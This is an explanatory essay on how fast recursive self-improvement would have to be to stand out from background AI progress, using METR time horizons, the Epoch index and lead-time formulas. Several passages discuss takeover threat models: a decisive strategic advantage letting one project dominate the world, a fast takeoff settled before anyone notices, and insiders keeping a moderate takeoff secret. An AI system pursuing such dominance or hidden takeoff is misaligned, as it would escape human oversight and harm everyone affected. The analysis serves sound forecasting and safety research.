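# How fast recursive self-improvement would have to be to stand out from other AI progress

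## What recursive self-improvement is and what it is compared with

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades nobody knew how to make such machines. AI agents now write code and run experiments at the companies that make the leading systems, so each system contributes to the next.

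The speed of recursive self-improvement at one company is hard to judge because its competitors' AI is improving too, partly by the same means. A gain that looks enormous compared with last year's model may be about as large as the rest of the field's gain over the same period.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its classic form. His argument is short enough to lay out whole:

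1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. A better machine can design a better one again, and so on.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He only implies the fourth step. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explicitly describes it as a chain in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

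Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that many people have since questioned it. One reason for doubt is that Good's argument includes no figures for how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and the gains go on halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Each step might also take anything from an afternoon to five years. Writers now mostly use "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case, in which each gain speeds up the next and progress accelerates sharply, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence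 explosion.

Good also described a more capable machine than recursive self-improvement requires. His machine outperforms people at everything, but a system that is merely useful in AI research can already shorten the wait for its successor. He also compared his machine with human intelligence, which changes so little from one decade to the next that any improvement will stand out if it continues long enough. The same improvement may not stand out when compared with other AI systems, which are also improving.

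### How much of the work AI does

The term now covers many degrees of AI involvement in AI development. In the most modest cases, a researcher uses an AI system to write some code. Ord's early examples include the use of AI in 2016 to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. In other cases, AI helps to improve the models it runs on or to train its successors. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives two examples from 2025. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including ones for training the models it runs on, and at the launch of GPT-5 an OpenAI researcher described a loop in which one model helps to generate training data for the next. In the most extreme case, an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor alone.

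Writers disagree about how broadly to define recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. Scribner (2026), in the Axios article *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports that 35 Chinese researchers have divided it into five levels. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to distinguish it from routine AI development. The broad definition works better for questions of speed, because a developer might double its pace while people still make all the important decisions. The case where AI does all the work can be called "full automation".

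The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a point in between, which he called the crossover, after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work on it does.

The *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, describes how AI agents are currently used in research. They write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Institute notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation of this process, with no need for human intervention. It is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons for progress to slow down as well as to speed up.

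Company figures cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* suggest how quickly AI systems are taking over research work from people. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Researchers often track this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. According to an OpenAI employee whose account Scribner relays, the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them. As recently as January, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) could report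 in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of a workshop on the subject, only that AI was an increasingly integral part of the research pipeline and that some observers took this as a sign of full automation to come.

The share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds the work up, though. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast.

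### Three comparisons

Recursive self-improvement differs from other AI progress mainly in the source of the improvement. Ordinary AI progress draws on resources from outside the AI, such as more chips, money and researchers. Computing power has grown exponentially for a long time, but the human researchers who use it have not become smarter or faster. With self-improvement, the AI being improved also does the research, so a better system makes the next one arrive sooner. GovAI estimates that thousands of people work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel.

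Whether a self-improving system would stand out depends on what it is compared with. This baseline is usually called background progress, meaning the improvement AI would show without that system. People use the term for both the developer's own earlier trend and the progress of the rest of the field, and a system can stand out against one but not the other.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to the capabilities of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" measured against the company's own past. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when capabilities advance, or look set to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI's contribution to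 the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The company's staff would normally see such a change first because they have the records of their own training runs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They expect outsiders who must infer it from indirect signals to track it far less well than the companies could.

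A competitor wants to know instead whether the leader's advantage is growing. That depends partly on the copying delay, the time a rival needs to reproduce a leader's advance. If the leader's methods become known within weeks, the leader may improve very quickly and still never be far ahead. The other extreme is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* over whether one project could outgrow all the others in this way.

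Most people would notice either of these things only through changes in jobs, prices and output, so for them the comparison is with the world economy, where the lag may be long. Sarma and colleagues separate the capability of AI from its deployment, and they cite a survey of AI researchers that covered both. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Both dates come from 2023 and now look outdated, and the wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten or fifteen years. The gap between the dates still shows that respondents expected deployment to lag behind capability.

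The same speedup can stand out in one comparison and not in another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a finding by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That stands out against Anthropic's own past. But a rival following exactly the same path six months behind would double its pace six months later, and the two would then advance equally fast. Measured in time, Anthropic's lead would still be six months. A change of this size inside two companies also might not show up in any country's output statistics.

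The imaginary rival has, however, fallen further behind in capability. Its six-month delay amounted to six months of progress before the speedup, and now amounts to a year of progress at the old rate. Ord warns more generally that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Whether a system is pulling ahead of its competitors therefore depends on whether its lead is measured in months or in capability.

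A developer can also stand out from the field without self-improvement. If its rivals lose access to chips and slow down, it will pull ahead even though its own pace has not changed.

### Measuring the difference

Effective compute, which comes up in nearly every argument about recursive self-improvement, is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with twice the chips, and with algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result, has six times the effective compute. Ord describes a model of AI labour that uses the same product, in which the same chips can do more research when algorithms become more efficient.

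A speed multiple is how many years of progress, at the background rate, a system or developer makes in one calendar year. Three years' progress in six months is a speed multiple of six. The multiple means little without a stated background rate. In the Anthropic example above, the company's multiple is two relative to its own past pace, but one relative to its rival once the rival has also doubled its pace.

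The speed multiple is different from the labour speedup, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI. The labour speedup can be much larger, because a programmer who writes code five times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

Generation time is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In his model, generation time largely determines how explosive recursive self-improvement can become.

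### Three takeoff speeds

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to his 2014 book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories leave out takeoffs that last weeks. Like Good, Bostrom measured against something fixed. His human baseline is the ability of people as of 2014, and a later mark on the same scale is the combined ability of all humanity in that year. A takeoff speed therefore doesn't show which project is ahead, because two projects could take off side by side, each within a year.

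The duration does change what standing out would involve. Suppose, for illustration, that getting from human level to far beyond it takes ten years of progress at the background rate. A system that did it in three days would have to progress at about 1,200 times that rate. Meanwhile, the rest of the field would make less than a hundredth of a year's progress, and no rival could copy anything in time. The system would progress faster than everything it is compared with, yet perhaps nobody would see it happen. Bostrom thought that in the fast case, the outcome could be settled before anyone noticed anything unusual.

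To cover the same distance in thirty years, a system would need a multiple of only one third, so ordinary progress would get there first. A slow takeoff therefore needs no speedup. It would give news time to spread, competitors decades to adopt whatever worked, and the wider economy time to change along with the technology. Only the slow case has anything like a precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took even longer. Bostrom granted this but still thought a slow takeoff improbable, arguing that improvement may become easier around human level, when a project can add hardware and feed the system all of human writing.

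The moderate case is the hardest to distinguish from ordinary progress. Covering the distance in one year would require ten times the background rate of progress. Covering it in five years would require twice the background rate, which is about the multiple METR found at Anthropic. Over such a period, rivals can copy some advances and miss others. Bostrom thought a small group of insiders might keep a moderate takeoff secret as it happened. GovAI describes an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, which falls mostly in this range. In this range, a modest error in estimating background progress could hide a real speedup or suggest one that didn't happen.

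## How fast AI improves in general

The length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every four months, compared with about every seven months before 2024. These figures come from METR's time horizons, one of the two main ways of measuring how fast AI improves in general. The other combines many separate tests into one scale.

### Time horizons

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. AI agents then try each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve for each agent, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length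 at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original trend, which began with models from 2019, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and about 131 days for models since 2023. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Small differences in doubling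 time have a large effect within a year. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

These rates apply mainly to work that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Choosing what to study is part of AI research, so progress on METR's software tasks may overstate how fast AI is becoming able to do research alone.

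### Many tests on one scale

A single test is useful for only a few years at most. Early models all score near zero, later ones all score near 100 per cent, and in neither case can anyone tell which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, gets around this by linking tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D*, and assume that

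score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Models that took both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so GPT-5 can share a scale with models that hardly anyone uses any more.

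The fit uses no release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a fairly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. The public index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Those two models are about 0.84 units apart in the fit, so 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 points a year on the index. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6 Astra's score was 16 points above that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

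The line has one visible bend, in April 2024, where Ho and colleagues found that progress rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, a 1.95-fold increase. They also derived a formula for converting capability into time horizon, which matched METR's measurements fairly well. It gives doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months for the two rates, close to METR's seven and four. The two measures overlap in the models they cover and partly in the skills they test, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would be.

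### Computing power and better algorithms

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to separate the effect of training compute from that of training methods. They compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family differ in training compute but share training methods, so the differences in their capability show the effect of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by one. Ten times the compute therefore raised capability by about 0.39 units, equal to about eight months of progress at the average rate.

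The best models improved faster than expected from their compute alone, and the researchers attributed the difference, about 0.3 units a year, to better algorithms. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The rest of the total 0.55 units, about 0.25 a year, is left for growth in training compute, which by the same formula implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two factors gives growth in effective compute of roughly 27-fold a year.

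The split is much less certain than the total. The estimate for algorithms ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year, depending on the LLaMA family used. The split matters for recursive self-improvement because researchers, human or AI, can find better algorithms far more quickly than anyone can build chip factories. Speeding up research would therefore speed up AI more if algorithms account for most of current progress.

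### Two years of progress in one

If the field gains 13 points a year on the index and one developer gains 26, that developer has made two years of progress in one, a speed multiple of two. For time horizons, the speed multiple is measured in doublings. If the field's time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year and grows 8-fold. A developer that made two years of progress in one would double its horizon six times, a 64-fold increase. A developer whose horizon is twice as long as expected at the end of the year is one doubling ahead, which is only four months of extra progress.

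All this assumes that every point or doubling is the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear case of unequal steps in METR's data. They estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, they found a fairly steady relationship between length and difficulty, but they see no reason to assume that it will continue for much longer tasks.

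Unequal steps between scores matter less when judging a developer that is catching up. If the field took a year to go from 140 to 150 and a latecomer does it in six months, the latecomer has made a year's progress in six months, regardless of how large an improvement each point represents. A leader's speed is harder to judge because nobody has reached the same scores at the background rate. Judging it requires assuming that the old trend would have continued, with the next ten points taking as long as the last ten.

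Measurement errors have little effect on the estimated doubling time if they affect old and new models alike. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but changed the doubling time by no more than 10 per cent. Errors that affect only the newest models distort the trend more. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent and those of older models by less. At a four-month doubling time, a 20 per cent cut removes more than a month of apparent progress.

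The choice of tests also affects which model seems to be ahead. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trails it by three, 164 to 167, on software engineering alone. At 13 points a year, Astra is about two months ahead overall and nearly three months behind on software engineering. Neither scale fully captures practical usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

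### Which years to compare with

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table shows what these figures and METR's would imply for a hypothetical new system whose horizon doubles every 60 days.

| Baseline | Source | Doubling time | Speed multiple of the new system |
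|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of 2025 | Greenblatt | 210 days | 3.5 |
| 2019 onwards | METR | 196 days | 3.3 |
| 2024 | Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.1 |
| 2025 | Greenblatt | 135 days | 2.3 |
| 2023 onwards | METR | 131 days | 2.2 |
| Latest estimate | Faisal | 3.6 months | 1.8 |

Every row describes the same system, but its progress per year ranges from under two years' worth to three and a half. The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. For models since 2023, METR's old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the new set gave 131 days.

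In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon that the best AI model would reach by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median guess to 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Going from 5 to 12 hours takes about one and a quarter doublings. That is almost nine months of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or five months at the newer rate of one every four months, so the new model's speed multiple was about 3.5 or about 2, depending on which rate is used.

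It might also have been far from both. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to test the model properly. The bottom of that range would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5. Cotra still took the result seriously, partly because the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. She raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours. The work week that Faisal reports in November lies between her two forecasts.

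The best baseline depends on the comparison. The recent trend is better for judging whether a developer is outpacing its rivals, because it measures how fast those rivals are moving. A long trend is better for judging whether the pace of AI progress as a whole has changed, and it is less sensitive to one or two unusual models. But it can make a company that is only keeping up with the field look exceptional, because the whole field has made nearly two years of progress a year since April 2024, measured against the earlier rate.

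### A baseline that already contains self-improvement

Another drawback of recent trends is that AI helped produce them. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Other developers also use AI for research, so the field's current pace already includes some self-improvement.

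Suppose the field would gain 10 points a year without AI's help and gains 15 with it. A developer that gains 30 points a year has a speed multiple of two relative to the actual field, but three relative to the field without AI's help.

An older baseline avoids most of this contamination but differs from the present in other ways. Developers now have more chips, staff and money than in 2023, and they use different training methods. Ho and colleagues think the speedup of 2024 probably came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The speedup began when Claude was writing very little of Anthropic's code, so the pace of progress can nearly double with little help from AI.

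The other option is to estimate how much AI assistance adds and subtract it. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt put it at only about 1.6 times, which Todd reckons would make AI progress as a whole about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace. On these estimates, the rate without AI's help could be anywhere from just over half to about five sixths of the observed rate.

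### Was Claude Mythos Preview a break in the trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd reports that the new model represented about six months of progress on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. People disagreed about whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump from an unusually large training run.

Anthropic's estimates of the speedup varied with when the faster trend was assumed to begin. If it began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began with Opus 4.6, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends on two models released two months apart, so one unusually good result could account for most of that speedup.

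Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's public index. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version included more tests of coding and agentic work. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, but one converted the scores to allow comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. If the reader is right, the charts don't conflict, because Mythos was well ahead of Anthropic's own trend and about where the field's best model should have been. Todd notes that Anthropic had previously lagged on the index, and a company that is catching up would show this pattern.

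Todd had also heard that Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. That could distort a comparison with other companies, but it wouldn't explain the speedup within Anthropic, because stretching a scale enlarges old and new gains by the same proportion.

The evidence that Mythos had a larger training run was mostly its price. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic also used five times the training compute, the formula from Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 0.27 units, or five to six months of progress. That alone could explain nearly the whole jump. But price is only a rough guide to size, and size is only a rough guide to training compute. If this explanation is right, the next models should have fallen back towards the old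 trend, because a developer can't increase its compute fivefold every two months.

Few of the figures suggested that AI research assistants had caused the jump. Mythos's developers had only earlier models to help them, and Anthropic staff had estimated in February that Opus 4.6 roughly doubled their productivity. After interviewing those involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret. Todd also considered whether models were learning general skills for long tasks and would keep improving faster on them. He thought chance, catching up or a large training run were more likely explanations, but ruled nothing out.

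METR's time horizon might have helped to settle the question, but METR could report only that Mythos's horizon was at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend, as the large-run explanation would predict. But METR reported in November that Anthropic had been progressing roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the increase on Anthropic's own index as 1.9-fold, which matches the lower of Anthropic's two spring estimates and is less than half the higher one. One large training run could explain Mythos, but it would be a poor explanation for a speedup that lasted a year, unless Anthropic's training compute also kept growing faster than before.

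## How much faster a system must improve to pull ahead

A system that improves twice as fast as its rivals gains a year's lead on them every year. It would have to improve 13 times as fast as they do to gain a year's lead in a month, and 366 times as fast to gain it in a day. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and they assume that rivals keep their current pace and copy nothing. If rivals speed up or copy the system's advances, the size of its lead may depend heavily on how it is measured.

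### A lead in time

Let *m* be the system's speed multiple, with the rest of the field's original pace as the background rate. In one calendar year the system makes *m* years of progress and its rivals make one, so it gains *m* − 1 years on them. The time *T* that it needs to gain *D* years on them, with both in years, is

*T* = *D* / (*m* − 1).

To get a one-year lead, a system that starts level with its rivals has to gain one year on them (*D* = 1), and a system that starts six months behind has to gain a year and a half (*D* = 1.5).

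| Time taken to reach a one-year lead | Speed multiple if it starts level | Speed multiple if it starts six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 2 | 2.5 |
| A month | 13 | 19 |
| A week | about 53 | about 79 |
| A day | 366 | about 549 |

The late start raises the required speed multiple by at most half, while cutting the time allowed for pulling ahead from a year to a month raises it more than sixfold. Small speed advantages take a long time to show. A system 10 per cent faster than the field would need ten years to build a one-year lead, and after its first year it would be about five weeks ahead.

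Published speed multiples use different baselines, so using them in the formula requires some care. METR (2025) asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which is a speed multiple of three. A developer that achieved this while its rivals kept to the 2018–2024 pace would gain four years of progress on them in two years. If all developers sped up equally, none would gain on the others.

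*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many weeks of work without AI would produce the same progress as one week with it. The multiplier runs from 5, for AI that can do the job of the best human coder, to 2,000 for superintelligence. If these figures are used in the formula, 5 gives a one-year lead in three months, and 2,000 gives it in under four and a half hours. But the multiplier compares a project that uses AI with the same project without it, and the project's rivals will have AI too. It also covers only software progress. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, better algorithms account for a little over half of current progress, so making software progress five times as fast, with computing power growing as before, would make overall progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

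Now suppose the rivals also speed up, making *n* years of old-rate progress each year. The system then gains *m* − *n* years of old-rate progress on them annually. With *m* = 3 and *n* = 2, it gains one year of old-rate progress annually, the same as with *m* = 2 against rivals at the old pace, but the rivals now cover that distance in six months.

A lead in time is how long rivals would need, at their present pace, to reach the leader's present level. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's system is today, which can be measured in years of progress at the old rate. The two are equal while rivals keep to the old rate, but the lead in time is smaller once rivals speed up. If the leader progresses at *m* times the old rate and its rivals at *n* times, the lead in time grows by *m*/*n* − 1 years per year. To gain a one-year lead in time within a month over rivals who have doubled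 their pace, a system would have to progress at 26 times the old rate.

### A share of the total

A system can be well ahead of each rival and still do little of the world's AI research. For a tiny project that grows quickly, it may be more useful to ask when the project will match everyone else combined.

Let *s* be the system's share of the world's AI research capacity, meaning the amount of research work that it can do. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of its capacity and *b* the growth rate for the rest of the world, both compounded continuously, so that doubling every year corresponds to a rate of about 0.69. The system reaches half the total after

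*T* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (*g* − *b*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At the start, the rest of the world has (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much capacity as the system. That ratio shrinks at the rate *g* − *b*, and the system holds half the total when the ratio reaches one.

If the system starts with 1 per cent of the world's total, the rest of the world has 99 times as much, and the system must double about 6.6 more times than the rest to catch up. If the rest doubles every year, a system that doubles every six months gains one doubling a year on the rest and needs about 6.6 years. A system that doubles monthly gains eleven a year and needs about seven months, and one that doubles daily needs about a week.

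Epidemiologists use the same mathematics for a new variant of a virus. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* derives the S-shaped curve that a variant's share follows when the variant and the older strain both grow exponentially. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* shows equivalently that the logarithm of the odds (the variant's share divided by everything else's) rises in a straight line with slope *g* − *b*. The share itself hardly changes at first. In the monthly example, the system would hold about 6 per cent of the world's capacity after three months, half after seven and 85 per cent after ten.

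The starting share matters less than the difference between the two growth rates. A system that doubled monthly from 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would need about eleven months to reach half the total, rather than seven. A speed multiple doesn't give the difference in growth rates, because the same multiple can correspond to a small difference or a large one. A system that doubles every six months while the rest doubles yearly is growing at twice the rest's rate, and so is a system that doubles twice a month while the rest doubles monthly. Starting from 1 per cent, the first would reach half the total in 6.6 years and the second in 6.6 months.

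If everyone grows at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the American economy, which is about eight times the size of the British one and would remain so. But if growth accelerates with size, a head start alone is enough to pull further ahead. Forethought uses a curve on which the growth rate is proportional to size. Suppose two projects on that curve share nothing and have equally good methods, but one starts twice as large as the other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by only about 80 per cent, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

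Forethought also has a calculation for a single company, about physical capital rather than research. If a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines could double them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. This is the share formula with *s* at about 0.25 per cent and *b* at nearly zero. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. At one doubling a year, the company would take almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and it would have to keep its advantage throughout.

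A large share of research capacity also adds less speed than one might expect. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. At that rate, 99 times the computing power would make a project about ten times as fast. A project with half of the world's capacity would stand out economically or industrially, but its share wouldn't show how much better its AI was than the nearest rival's.

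### Rivals that copy

Both formulas leave out copying. The simplest way to include it is to assume that rivals follow the leader's exact path after a fixed copying delay of *L* years. A rival today is then where the leader was *L* years ago. If the leader has moved at *m* times the old rate since then, the lead in capability is

*m* × *L*

years of old-rate progress. With a six-month delay it is one year at *m* = 2, as for Anthropic's imaginary rival, and six years at *m* = 12. The lead in time is six months in both cases.

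Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, relied on this kind of conversion. He considered a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that short leads would then be worth as much as very long ones had been. A three-year lead would be like one of 30 to 300 years. (He also equated six months with 15 to 150 years, though by his own assumption it should be 5 to 50.)

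He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had been wrong to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate down a slip road, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. *m* × *L* describes this case. He then supposes that 90 per cent of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, which he likens to a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in ideas now grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. If everyone moves ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

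How far the leader pulls ahead therefore depends heavily on whether rivals speed up after it or along with it. In the table, the leader starts six months ahead of a single rival, with both moving at the old pace. The table shows their positions one year after the leader speeds up to 12 times that pace.

| What the rival does | Lead in capability, in old-rate progress | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
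| Keeps to the old pace | 11.5 years | 11.5 years |
| Follows the leader's path six months later | 6 years | 6 months |
| Speeds up at the same moment as the leader | 6 months | about 2 weeks |

In the middle row, the gap in capability grows for six months and then stops, because by then the rival is improving just as fast. To add a year of old-rate progress to its lead, a developer has to gain it within the copying delay, which requires a multiple of at least 1 + 1/*L*. The minimum multiple is 3 for a six-month delay, 13 for a one-month delay and about 53 for a one-week delay. With a one-month delay, a developer could triple its pace for years and never add more than two months of old-rate progress to its lead.

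A growing gap doesn't always mean that anyone has pulled ahead. Koenig's *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag* (1992) describes a follower country that is steadily catching up with the leader. The leader's technology doubles every five years and the follower's every three and a third. Between 1970 and 1990 the follower goes from 20 years behind to 10, yet the gap grows from 15 units of capability to 192, only because Koenig subtracts one exponentially growing number from another. Measured in doublings, the follower goes from four behind to two. The same can happen with AI time horizons. If horizons double every four months, a leader at 40 hours and a rival at 20 will be at 320 and 160 a year later. The difference has grown from 20 hours to 160, but the rival is still one doubling, or four months, behind.

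The fixed delay is a simplification, since some advances leak within days and others stay secret for years. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, instead assumes that copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year. In his example the rate is 0.14 a year, which halves the gap about every five years if nothing else widens it. If progress is counted in years, a leader gains *m* − 1 years annually while copying closes the gap at rate *c*, so the gap settles at (*m* − 1)/*c*. If copying alone would halve the gap every six months, *c* is about 1.4, and the gap settles at about 0.7 years for *m* = 2 and 8 years for *m* = 12. The fixed six-month delay gave one year and six years, so the choice of model changes the result by about a third for multiples like these.

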